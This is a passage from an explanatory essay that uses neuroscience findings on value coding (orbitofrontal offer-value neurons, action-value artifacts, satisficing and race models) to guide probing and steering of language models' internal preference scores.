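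They also steered one task at a time, which comes closer to the third test. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score enough always made the model choose the other, but raising a task's score made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. A model that compared two scores on an open-ended scale should respond about equally to increases and decreases. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most harmless tasks already score near the maximum. Alternatively, the model may mainly avoid low-scoring tasks and choose among the rest in some other way. If the scores are near a maximum, raising them should have a much larger effect on tasks that the model rates low.

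The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted utilities better there than in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in Qwen's architecture, which activates only some of its parts for each token. Even in Gemma, the probe generalised best in layer 32, while steering worked best in layer 23. Several unrelated directions also predicted its preferences.

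## Offer-value and chosen-value neurons as a model for network analysis

For two decades, neuroscientists have inferred from a subject's choices how much each option is worth to it, then looked for those values in its brain activity. Studies of language models' preferences have only begun to do the same. The neuroscientists' methods can distinguish a score for an option from a record of the decision, and their disputes show how easily the two are confused. Most of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

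### Choosing between juices

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. These choices have no correct answer, so the experimenters had to infer from them what each juice was worth to the animal. If a monkey offered one drop of juice A or two drops of juice B picks each equally often, then a drop of A is worth two drops of B to that monkey, and the value of every offer can be expressed in drops of B.

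Real choices are noisy, so researchers fit a curve. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, use a model that is equivalent to

P(A) = (ρ·q(A))^η / ((ρ·q(A))^η + q(B)^η)

where q is the amount of each juice, ρ is the value of A relative to B, and η says how consistently the animal takes the better offer. This is a softmax over the logarithms of the two values, with η as its scale. With ρ = 2 and η = 5, the monkey takes one drop of A over one drop of B 97% of the time, but takes it over three drops of B only 12% of the time.

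The recordings revealed three groups of neurons. Offer-value neurons encode the value of one juice on offer, chosen-value neurons encode the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and chosen-juice neurons encode which juice it takes. The table shows five offers to the monkey in the example, assuming that it always takes the more valuable one. All values are in drops of B.

| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen juice | Chosen value | Unchosen value |
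| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 A or 1 B | 2 | 1 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 1 A or 3 B | 2 | 3 | B | 3 | 2 |
| 2 A or 3 B | 4 | 3 | A | 4 | 3 |
| 3 A or 1 B | 6 | 1 | A | 6 | 1 |
| 1 A or 6 B | 2 | 6 | B | 6 | 2 |

The monkey accepts one drop of A in the first row and rejects it in the second. An offer-value neuron for A should fire equally in both rows, while a chosen-value neuron should fire more in the second. The chosen value is the same in the last two rows, so a chosen-value neuron should fire equally in both, even though the monkey chooses a different juice in each.

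Only the offer-value neurons provide a score for a rejected option. A chosen-value neuron is more like Leela's value head, which gives one number for the whole position. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports many chosen-value neurons in that region but no apparent offer-value neurons, although neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of the same animals did encode offer values. A region can therefore contain many value signals without containing a score for the option the animal rejected.

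A neuron could also fire in proportion to the value of A when the monkey chooses A and stay silent otherwise. In the three rows where the monkey chooses A, this neuron and a true offer-value neuron would both fire in proportion to the values 2, 4 and 6. Only trials in which the monkey rejects A can distinguish the two neurons.

The choice of offers matters for the same reason. Over the first three rows, the chosen value is always one drop more than the unchosen value, so an investigator could not tell which one a neuron encodes. Over all five rows, the two values are almost uncorrelated. Even then, the investigator cannot enter all four value columns into one regression, because the two offer values always add up to the chosen value plus the unchosen value.

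A neuron might also respond only to the amount or taste of the juice. To test this, experimenters can change how much a reward is worth to the animal without changing the reward itself. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, some rewards lost value faster than others, and the monkeys' choices and the neurons' responses changed accordingly. Changing a language model's persona, as Gilg and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

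### Scores before the comparison

If a neuron's response to an option depends on what else is on offer, it may already reflect a comparison. In a dueling network, for example, the output for one action falls when another action's advantage rises. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a follow-up study by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad that found neurons whose responses to an option do not depend on the alternative. In the article's restaurant example, the neurons respond the same to steak whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. One would expect this property, called menu invariance, of a score that a later mechanism compares with others. It would also help make choices transitive, meaning that someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon also prefers lobster to salmon.

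However, the neurons adapt to the range of offers. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, an offer-value neuron's firing rate rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available in the current setting. Suppose a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second for no juice and 25 for the best offer. An offer worth 4 drops produces 25 spikes per second if it is the best available, but only 15 if offers go up to 8 drops. A decoder fitted in the first setting would convert 15 spikes per second to a value of 2 drops.

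Changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences in the study, so the decision circuit must correct for the adaptation somewhere. A probe of a neural network could produce the same error as the decoder if the network rescales its scores to fit the options in the prompt. An investigator might then see an unchanged option's score fall and conclude that a rival had suppressed it. Varying the range across blocks of prompts, and the rival within each block, would separate rescaling from suppression.

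### Scores that take turns

An option's score may be present only some of the time. Rich and Wallis (2016) decoded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex during individual decisions in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*. They found that the activity alternates rapidly between representing the values of the available options, in patterns that predict the choice. If the switches come at different times on different trials, averaging over trials blends the two values and makes it look as if the neurons represent both at once.

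A decoder needs training examples with known answers, as Wallis points out in a review of such methods. During a choice, nobody knows which option the animal is considering at a given moment. One solution is to train the decoder on trials with a single option and apply it to trials with two. Gilg and colleagues similarly trained their preference probes on prompts that contained one task.

In *The Road Not Taken*, Steiner and Redish (2012) studied rats that had to choose where to go for food. At difficult decisions, the rats sometimes paused and turned back and forth, and neural activity representing reward rose immediately after each turn. When a rat arrived and found nothing, this activity fell and then switched to representing the site that would have had a reward.

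This score for an unchosen option appears after the error, so it cannot have influenced the choice that led to the error. It might help the rat choose better next time. Decoding the value of a rejected option with a probe provides evidence about selection only if the probe uses activity from before the system has chosen.

In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), monkeys saw two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two. A single neuron that tracks this difference is better evidence of comparison than a linear probe that recovers it, because the probe can do the subtraction itself, as Kirin explained.

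### Stimulation and inactivation

Correlations between firing and value do not show that the brain uses the values to choose. Working with monkeys, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether it does and concluded that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to choices, according to Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises evidence that electrical stimulation of this region can bias or disrupt economic decisions.

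The fitted curve helps interpret these effects. Raising the value of B lowers ρ, which moves the point at which the monkey is indifferent. Damaging the comparison lowers η, which makes choices more erratic around the same point. If η drops from 5 to 2, the monkey in the example will take one drop of A over three drops of B 31% of the time instead of 12%, but it will still be indifferent between one drop of A and two of B.

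An electric current can excite neurons for both juices at once, which makes it hard to change only one option's score. Range adaptation can still make the current's effect on choice predictable. Suppose the neurons for each juice use 20 spikes per second to cover their range, and A ranges up to 4 drops in value while B ranges up to 8. If a current adds 2 spikes per second to all of them, and the circuit corrects for range, the current adds 0.4 drops to the value of A and 0.8 to the value of B. Choices should then shift towards B, and swapping the ranges should reverse the shift, which general damage would not be expected to cause.

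*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation disrupted value comparison without altering the offer values, and concludes that neurons in the region take part in the comparison. The choices alone would not establish this, because a current that made the offer values noisier from trial to trial, without changing their average, would also lower η and leave ρ unchanged.

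Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) inactivated the inner part of this region in rats. Neither this nor their earlier inactivation of the outer part affected economic choices. Inactivating the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task that requires more work for each successive reward, so the method worked. But inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted choices between juices in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, and in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a deeper structure important for learning from reward, to make economic decisions.

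Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their values. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, propose that rodents use the region's value signals to learn rather than to choose. An animal that has lost one source of values might also use another, as a language model can when an experimenter ablates one of its components.

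### Neurons that only seem to encode action values

Another line of research looks for neurons in the striatum that encode the value of each action. In these experiments, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions and learns which one pays off more often. Researchers usually assume that it keeps a value for each action and updates the chosen one after every trial:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

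where R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. Researchers fit this model to the choices and then test whether each neuron's firing correlates with exactly one of the two estimated values.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that this method finds action-value neurons where there are none. It classified 42% of simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unrelated to the task, as action-value neurons. This was the same percentage it correctly identified among simulated neurons that did encode action values. The method also classified 23% of real neurons, recorded in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, as action-value neurons when their activity was matched with values from an unrelated simulation.

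The method fails because the usual significance test treats trials as independent. Learned values and the firing of many neurons both change slowly over a session, and two slow curves often rise or fall together by chance. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not reduce the errors, because the test counted each trial as new evidence and therefore accepted weaker correlations as significant.

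The second problem is that a neuron can encode a propensity and pass for one that encodes a value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no action values, only a single number W, and chooses action 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

The learner raises W after a rewarded action 1 or an unrewarded action 2, and lowers it otherwise. Two action values could still be fitted to its behaviour, and 38% of simulated neurons that fired in proportion to P qualified as action-value neurons. Their firing roughly tracks the difference between the fitted values, so it correlates with both, in opposite directions. But the firing is noisy, and often only one of the correlations is significant. If each had an independent 40% chance of reaching significance, exactly one would do so in 48% of neurons and both in only 16%. Adding the animal's choice to the regression only reduced the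 share that qualified to 36%.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose two remedies. One is a permutation test of whether a neuron correlates better with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions, which change just as slowly. The other is to run a new experiment in which the reward probabilities vary randomly between trials, then regress each neuron's firing on the sum and the difference of these probabilities. A neuron that encodes Q(1) should correlate with both, because Q(1) is half the sum plus half the difference, while one that encodes the propensity should correlate only with the difference. This works only if the two actions' probabilities have the same variance, since otherwise the sum and the difference correlate with each other.

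| Simulated neurons | Usual method | Permutation test | Sum and difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action value | 42% | 29% | 32% |
| Random drift | 42% | about 10% | 0.2% |
| Propensity | 38% | not given | 5% |

The table shows how many neurons of each kind were classified as action-value neurons. About 10% would pass the first two methods by chance. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the permutation test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the share of action-value neurons dropped from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance. The test also misses more true action-value neurons than the usual method, so this result weakens the evidence for them without showing that they don't exist.

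Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defend the claim that action-value neurons exist in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some neurons of the striatum. Creating values experimentally has an advantage over only observing them, but these values also came from a model fitted to the animals' choices, so they need the same controls.

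Drift is less of a problem in the juice experiments, because the offers change from trial to trial and the animal doesn't have to learn them during the session. It is also less of a problem in networks with fixed weights, if investigators test them on separate inputs. The problem returns when the data are successive moves in a game, tokens in a text or stages of training. Shuffling the labels, which is the usual check, would then be misleading because it destroys the slow changes that produce accidental correlations. Labels from a different game or text would preserve those changes.

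Value can be confused with propensity in network analysis too. A unit that tracks how strongly the model favours A over B will correlate with the value of A, and an investigator who tests only for that correlation will mistake the unit for one that scores A. The sum-and-difference regression would be easy to run in a language model.

### The case against values in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) question whether the brain normally assigns values to options. By value they mean a single number on a common scale for apples, money and free time. They accept that people behave as if they computed such numbers, but cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry. The brain may be able to compute values when it has to, but they doubt that it makes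 most decisions this way.

Some researchers argue that value is hard to measure independently of choice. Preferences depend on attention, recent choices and how the experimenter asks. If all of these count as changes in an option's value, any behaviour fits some set of values and the concept explains nothing. Different ways of eliciting preferences also give different answers, which suggests that people construct a preference when asked. Neurons whose activity correlates with value may instead encode attention, planned actions or vigour, which also correlate with value.

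Hayden and Niv also point to ways of choosing that need no overall value, such as the priority heuristic. A person using it compares the options on one attribute and moves to the next only if the options are too close on the first. Take three flats with rents of 500, 540 and 580 and areas of 40, 50 and 60 square metres. Suppose someone picks the flat with the lower rent, but picks the larger flat if the rents differ by less than 50. They will prefer the second flat to the first and the third to the second. But they will also prefer the first to the third, which costs 80 more, so no fixed score for each flat could produce all three choices.

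This person compares options by their attributes, not by an overall score. An investigator looking for a score might still mistake rent for one, because rent affects the choice and a decoder could recover it. To tell the two apart, the investigator could make the more expensive flat larger. As long as the rents differ by 50 or more, this should never change the person's choice, whereas it would eventually reverse a choice based on an overall score.

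In the alternative that Hayden and Niv develop furthest, the brain learns directly what to do, as the simulated learner with the single number W does. They argue that the brain may learn such a policy from rewards without ever estimating what the options are worth. Menu invariance is some evidence against this, at least in the juice experiments, because a propensity to take A should fall when B improves. Hayden and Niv reply that many supposed value signals do change with the options on offer, and range adaptation is one such change.

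Even if this argument is right, a network could still compare option scores. The argument is against a universal scale, while an option score only has to rank the options in one situation. Leela's logits can't be compared with anything outside chess, but that doesn't matter for the four tests. The argument applies more strongly to *Utility Engineering* and similar work on language models, which looks for one scale that covers things as different as pet parrots and the legal rights of AIs.

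### Networks trained to make the same choices

Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained artificial networks on the juice task using only rewards as feedback. Their system has two recurrent networks: a decision network that receives the offers and chooses between them, and a value network that uses the decision network's activity to predict the reward. This prediction serves as a baseline in training, so the decision network learns from the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The inputs give the type and amount of each juice but not its worth. In one version, the researchers made a drop of juice A worth 2.2 drops of juice B, and the trained system chose as if a drop of A were worth 2.0 drops of B.

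About 60% of the active units in the value network encoded offer values, 20% chosen value and 20% the choice. This mix closely resembles that of the orbitofrontal cortex, but the value network does not take part in the choice, so an experimenter could delete it after training and the system would choose exactly as before. Its offer-value units would pass the first test, because an investigator could read the rejected juice's value from them, but fail the third, because changing them would not affect the choice. Song and colleagues suggest that some brain regions that process rewards may likewise be necessary for learning a task but not for performing it, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' claim about rats.

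The decision network also contained units with varied responses, and any comparison must take place in that network, but Song and colleagues did not trace it. Battista and colleagues traced it in a newer design, in which a single recurrent network both makes the choice and predicts the reward. The network has 256 units, and each unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits all of them, as most neurons do. Battista and colleagues trained 20 such networks on five tasks, including choices between uncertain rewards, between bundles, among three goods, and between two goods offered one after the other. The networks chose the most valuable offer in more than 90% of trials.

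Every network had units encoding offer values, units encoding the chosen value and units encoding the choice. During a trial, the shares of these units peaked in that order. At the peak, 40% to 50% of units were tuned to one of the main variables, under a lenient criterion that required a variable to explain only 0.5% of the variation in a unit's activity. Most units responded to a mixture of variables, and only a small group of strongly tuned units specialised in a single one. The output that predicts reward followed the chosen value, whichever good the network chose.

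The networks computed values in the connections from the inputs. To show where a good's worth is stored, Battista and colleagues trained 50 more networks, varying one good's worth across them. The relative value inferred from a network's choices rose with the average weight on that good's amount, which accounted for 84% of the variation. The input connections also approximated the product of amount and probability. In another experiment, ten networks were trained without offers in which amount and probability varied together, yet they chose well between such offers afterwards. A network that added the two would have made mistakes because, on scales from 0 to 1, an amount of 0.9 with a probability of 0.2 has a larger sum than 0.5 with 0.5, but a smaller product.

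The network compares the options in its recurrent connections. Excitatory units for one choice drive inhibitory units for the same choice, and these mainly suppress the excitatory units for the other choice. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar competition between directions in the Sokoban network, but in this network it runs through separate inhibitory units, as it would in a brain. At the output, the activity for a good reflected its value only in trials where the network chose that good, so an investigator who read only the output would find no score for the rejected one.

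Battista and colleagues then set all the recurrent connections to zero. The networks could no longer choose, but the values were still present in their activity. This result comes very close to meeting the fourth test. However, they measured the damage by how many trials the networks completed, and a network without recurrent connections may be unable to wait for the signal to respond, whichever option it would have chosen. Silencing smaller groups of units gives more specific evidence. Silencing the inhibitory units for the two choices reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory ones.

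With the recurrent connections removed, the main patterns in the activity followed the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The design allows only positive input weights, so without recurrence no unit's activity can fall when an offer improves, and no unit can subtract one offer from the other. The difference appears only in the pattern across units, because some respond more to the first good and others more to the second. A linear probe would therefore find the difference even though the network had not compared the offers.

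Researchers are now looking for the equivalent circuit in real brains. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on recordings from mice in which the timing of signals suggested that a winner-take-all comparison happens in layer 5 of the cortex. The original analysis assigned one variable to each neuron. Livi and colleagues repeated it with a regression that lets a neuron encode several variables but drops those that add little. According to the paper, the result does not depend on the one-variable assumption. The same check would be useful in artificial networks, where most units respond to mixtures of variables.

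### Applying the method to a trained network

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a language model compares two prizes, some cinema tickets and some coffee vouchers. The investigator first varies the number of tickets and the number of vouchers independently, over a range wide enough that the model often rejects each prize, and fits the curve for ρ and η. Say the model treats one ticket as worth two vouchers. Presenting the prizes in both orders will show how much the choice depends on position. The investigator should also find a context that changes ρ, such as telling the model that the cinema is far away, so that the value of a ticket changes while the number of tickets stays the same.

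The next step is to regress the activity of each unit, or each direction that a probe has found, on the values of both prizes. If a unit or direction represents the score of the vouchers, its activity should track their value even when the model chooses the tickets, should track the change in ρ, and should not depend on the number of tickets. It should also correlate with both the sum and the difference of the two values, which rules out a signal that only reflects which prize the model favors. The activations should come from before the model settles on an answer. If the trials come from one long conversation, the investigator should repeat the analysis with values from other conversations to see how strong a chance correlation can be.

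Then the investigator raises the score of the vouchers by a fixed amount, leaves the score of the tickets alone, and fits the curve again. Without the intervention, the model is indifferent between one ticket and two vouchers, two tickets and four vouchers, and three tickets and six vouchers. If it compares scores and the intervention is worth half a voucher, the indifference points should move to 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 vouchers. If they move to 1.5, 3 and 4.5 instead, the intervention has multiplied the value of each voucher. If the model takes the vouchers no matter how many tickets are offered, the intervention has probably overridden the comparison.

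The last step is to disable the component that seems to make the comparison, such as a group of attention heads. Choices should become erratic, with a lower η and the same ρ, and the investigator should still be able to decode the values of both prizes from the heads' input activations.

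## Choosing without comparing alternatives

If an investigator disables the attention heads that seem to compare two prizes and the model chooses as well as before, the investigator may have picked the wrong heads, or the model may have no component that compares options. A system can choose well without comparing them, for example by taking the first option that is good enough or by responding directly to the situation.

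### Selection and control

Abram Demski's 2019 post *Selection vs Control*, on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each one, and keep a good one. A control process, such as a thermostat, has only one attempt, because each action takes effect and the next has to start from the result. AlphaZero does both, since its search program selects among simulated lines while the moves it plays steer a single game. A controller can therefore work with or without a selection process inside it.

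Some controllers map the situation directly to a response without comparing alternatives. The direct network in the opening chess example works this way, and so does a network that outputs a steering angle as a single number. If it steers 2 degrees to the left for every 10 centimetres that the car is too far to the right, it steers 6 degrees for an error of 30 centimetres. It doesn't score 5 or 7 degrees as alternatives, so a probe couldn't find scores for rejected options.

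Direct mapping can fail when two different responses are both good. Suppose half the drivers in the training data swerved 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the other half 20 degrees right. If nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups, a network trained to minimise the squared error will output the average, 0 degrees, and hit the obstacle. A network that scored each angle separately would score both swerves high and 0 degrees low. But avoiding the obstacle isn't evidence that a network compares angles internally, because a softmax or argmax at the output could pick a side.

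### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) criticised economists for assuming that people know their options well, have stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. He proposed that people instead take the first option that reaches their aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. A year later, he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

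Suppose someone examines options worth 6, 9 and 12, in that order, and has an aspiration level of 8, meaning they will accept anything worth at least that much. They reject the first option and take the second, comparing each score only with the aspiration level. They never score the third option, although it is the best.

In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimization under risk, when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, when they are not.

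### Calculating the threshold

When the probabilities are known, we can calculate where the threshold should be. Suppose a person has found an option worth x and can pay a cost c to examine another, whose value z comes from a known distribution F. They can always return to the best option they have seen. A new option improves on x by z − x if it is better and by nothing if it is worse, so examining it is worthwhile if

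∫ (z − x) dF(z) > c

where the integral runs over all values of z above x. The left side shrinks as x grows. At one value of x, called the reservation value, the two sides are equal. The person should continue searching below it and stop above it. They don't need to plan further ahead, because x never falls: if one more look isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later either. The reservation value therefore doesn't depend on how many options are left.

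Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, derive this rule for a model in which each attempt to evaluate an option costs κ and succeeds with probability q, which makes c equal to κ/q. Their experiments used prizes with an exponential distribution and a mean of about $4. For this distribution, the left side is 4e^(−x/4), and the reservation value is

x = 4 ln(4/c)

This ignores a $35 cap on prizes, which hardly matters. If examining an option costs 50 cents, the person should accept the first prize worth at least $8.32. One prize in eight is worth at least that much. The reservation value falls to $5.55 if the cost doubles to $1, and rises to $22.18 if the cost stays at 50 cents but the average prize doubles to $8.

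The threshold rises with the average prize because there is more to gain by looking further. The threshold therefore summarises the alternatives without containing a score for any of them. Someone with a threshold of $8.32 who finds a $9 prize will take it whether a particular later prize is worth $12 or $30.

This could mislead an investigator who found a quantity in a network that rose whenever the rejected options were better on average. The quantity might be a threshold that the network had learned for that kind of situation. Changing one rejected option and nothing else would help to distinguish a threshold from a set of scores.

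### Do people search this way?

Caplin and colleagues tested satisficing with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as an arithmetic problem with 3 or 7 additions and subtractions, and each list had 10, 20 or 40 options. Calculating the amounts takes effort, but the experimenters know which option is best. In an experiment with 22 students and no time limit, the students did not choose the best option in almost 38% of rounds. On average across rounds, the option they chose was worth $3.12 less than the best one.

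A person's final choice alone doesn't show why they missed a better option. If someone takes $9 when $12 was available, they may not have seen the $12 option, or they may have miscalculated its value. Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that satisficing can explain any pattern of final choices if nobody knows the order in which people examined the options.

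The main experiment therefore recorded the provisional choices of 76 students. Each round lasted up to 120 seconds, and the students could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so it was in their interest to always select the best option they had found so far. If they examined options one at a time and evaluated each correctly, every switch should be to a more valuable option. For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches were to a more valuable option.

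The students also tended to stop after finding an option above a certain value. Caplin and colleagues estimated one value for each type of list, using the 68 students whose switches fitted sequential search clearly better than random switching. This stopping rule correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. Students who found a valuable option early stopped early, so a fixed time limit did not explain the data.

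Caplin and colleagues also fitted a rival model, in which a student evaluates every option with some error and picks the one that seems best. The table compares how often the students missed the best option with how often this model predicts they would.

| Options in the list | Operations per option | Estimated reservation value | Best option missed by students | Best option missed by rival model |
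| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 58.7% | 37.8% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38.0% | 25.3% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 80.9% | 44.4% |

The rival model produces too few mistakes, even though its assumed errors are large. For lists of 40 simple sums, the errors have a standard deviation of $3.54, almost as much as the average prize. Errors this large should also have made the students switch to worse options more often than they did.

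This is good evidence that the students left many options unexamined, but weaker evidence that they chose without comparing. A student who switches only to better options has to compare each new option with the one currently selected, and the payment scheme rewarded this. The scheme probably didn't create the habit, since students in the first experiment, who had no financial reason to select anything before the end, switched to a worse option in only 8% of rounds. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose under time pressure and found that they were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at. A satisficer who rejects everything below the threshold would need to compare items only after running out of options.

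*Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) gives a stricter test for cases where the order of search is visible. Under the satisficing model, a person should choose the last option they examined, unless they have examined them all. Anyone who regularly goes back to an earlier option is comparing it with later ones.

The thresholds only partly match the theory. They are lower for complicated sums, as the theory predicts if those sums cost more to examine. But they rise with the length of the list, whereas the optimal threshold would stay the same. By the formula above, the threshold of $9.54 for 10 simple sums implies a cost of 37 cents per option, while the threshold of $15.54 for 40 simple sums implies only 8 cents, although the sums are equally hard. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people apply a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through a large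 selection also teaches them what is available.

### The first move that comes to mind

Chess players have to think of their own options, and strong players often think of a good one immediately. Later researchers usually cite *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) for this. Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed in *Take The First* that experienced people generate options roughly in order of quality, so they do well to stop early and take the first. In their experiment with athletes, strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

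Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested this on 34 chess players, including six grandmasters. For each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, rated the moves on a five-point scale, following the method of Klein and colleagues. The players often kept their first move, and the quality of the moves declined from the first to the second and third. More time improved the choices of players just below master level but not those of the masters.

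*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 mostly weaker players and got a less clear result. The players kept their first move in only 37.3% of cases, and their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Higher-rated players also listed more candidate moves, although the theory predicts that experts generate fewer.

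Even when the first move is good, it isn't clear what produced it. The player may have recognised the position and retrieved a response. Or several moves may have competed before the player became aware of any of them, in which case the first move to come to mind had already won a comparison. The same ambiguity arises with Leela's policy head, which also gives good moves without visible deliberation. The instructions are also a problem, because asking players to list alternatives and choose the best one encourages them to compare moves they might otherwise never have considered.

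Stopping early can also mean missing a better option. The chess problems in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008) had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one, and the familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one. This would be expected if the familiar solution cleared a threshold and ended the search, but hard to explain if the players had correctly evaluated both solutions before choosing.

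### Accepting or rejecting one option at a time

An animal looking for food often meets one item at a time and only has to decide whether to eat it or move on. Suppose a nut contains 4 units of energy and takes 2 seconds to open, or 2 units per second. If the animal can gain 3 units per second by ignoring nuts and looking for better food, it should leave the nut. If better food becomes scarce and that rate drops to 1.5, the animal should open the nut. The average rate serves as a reservation value, and the animal can learn it from experience without keeping a score for any other item.

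In *A neuronal theory of sequential economic choice* (2018), Benjamin Hayden and Rubén Moreno-Bote apply this idea to economic choices in general. They propose that even when two options are in view, the brain evaluates the one it is attending to and then accepts it or turns to the other. The alternating activity that Rich and Wallis decoded from the orbitofrontal cortex fits this account well.

Those who think the brain compares options can point to offer-value neurons. Each juice has its own group of these neurons, which would be unnecessary if the brain only scored whatever it was attending to. Supporters of this view can also cite Setogawa and colleagues, who found neurons that encode the difference between two options.

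With only two options, the disagreement is partly about words. Accepting one option means giving up the other, so a sensible threshold for the first would be the value of the second, and an animal using this threshold would be comparing the two. The accounts differ if the threshold comes from past experience. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same pair of juices after a series of generous offers and after a series of poor ones. If the threshold reflects recent offers, the animal should reject the first juice more often after the generous series. If it reflects only the other juice, the animal should choose the same way both times, provided that it adapts to the range of offers without changing its preferences, as the monkeys in the earlier study did.

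### Races between options

In a race, each option has its own accumulator, the accumulators don't affect one another, and the first to reach a fixed bound determines the choice. In the opening chess example, the knight, rook and king moves scored 3, 1 and 0. If each accumulator grows by its score in every unit of time and the bound is 6, the best move, the knight's, wins after 2 units of time, while the rook move would need 6 to reach the bound.

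A race is a borderline case of comparison because its outcome depends on the options' relative scores. The only component that depends on more than one option is the one that detects the first option to finish and stops the others. It receives only a signal that an option has finished, not the scores.

With noise, a race can be impossible to distinguish from a softmax by its choices. Suppose option i finishes at a random time, with an exponential distribution and rate r(i). The probability that it finishes first is

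r(i) / Σ r(j)

If each rate is e^z(i), this is the softmax formula. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give rates of 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the three moves win 84%, 11% and 4% of the time, as in the softmax example at the start.

The race also predicts how long the choice takes. Its average duration is 1 divided by the sum of the rates, or 0.042 in this example. If the rook move's score rises from 1 to 2.5, the average falls to 0.030, because either of two strong candidates might now finish early. With mutual inhibition, a stronger rival makes the choice slower instead. In the earlier equations with β = 2, a unit with a score of 3 silences a rival with a score of 1 after 0.37 units of time, but takes about 1.5 to silence one with a score of 2.5.

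### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows how each mechanism should respond to four changes. For a race, the threshold is the bound an option has to reach.

| Mechanism | A rejected option improves | The options change order | More options appear | The threshold rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of all options | Wins once it has the highest score | No effect | A new option wins only if it has the highest score | There is no threshold |
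| First option above a threshold | Wins once it reaches the threshold, but only if it comes before the current choice | A different acceptable option may come first | No effect if they come after the current choice | Later and usually better choices |
| Independent race with noise | Wins more often, and choices get faster | No effect if all options start together | Each existing option wins less often, and choices get faster | Slower and usually more accurate choices |
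| Direct mapping | No effect unless the learned response covers the change | No effect unless the response depends on order | No effect unless the response covers them | There is no threshold |

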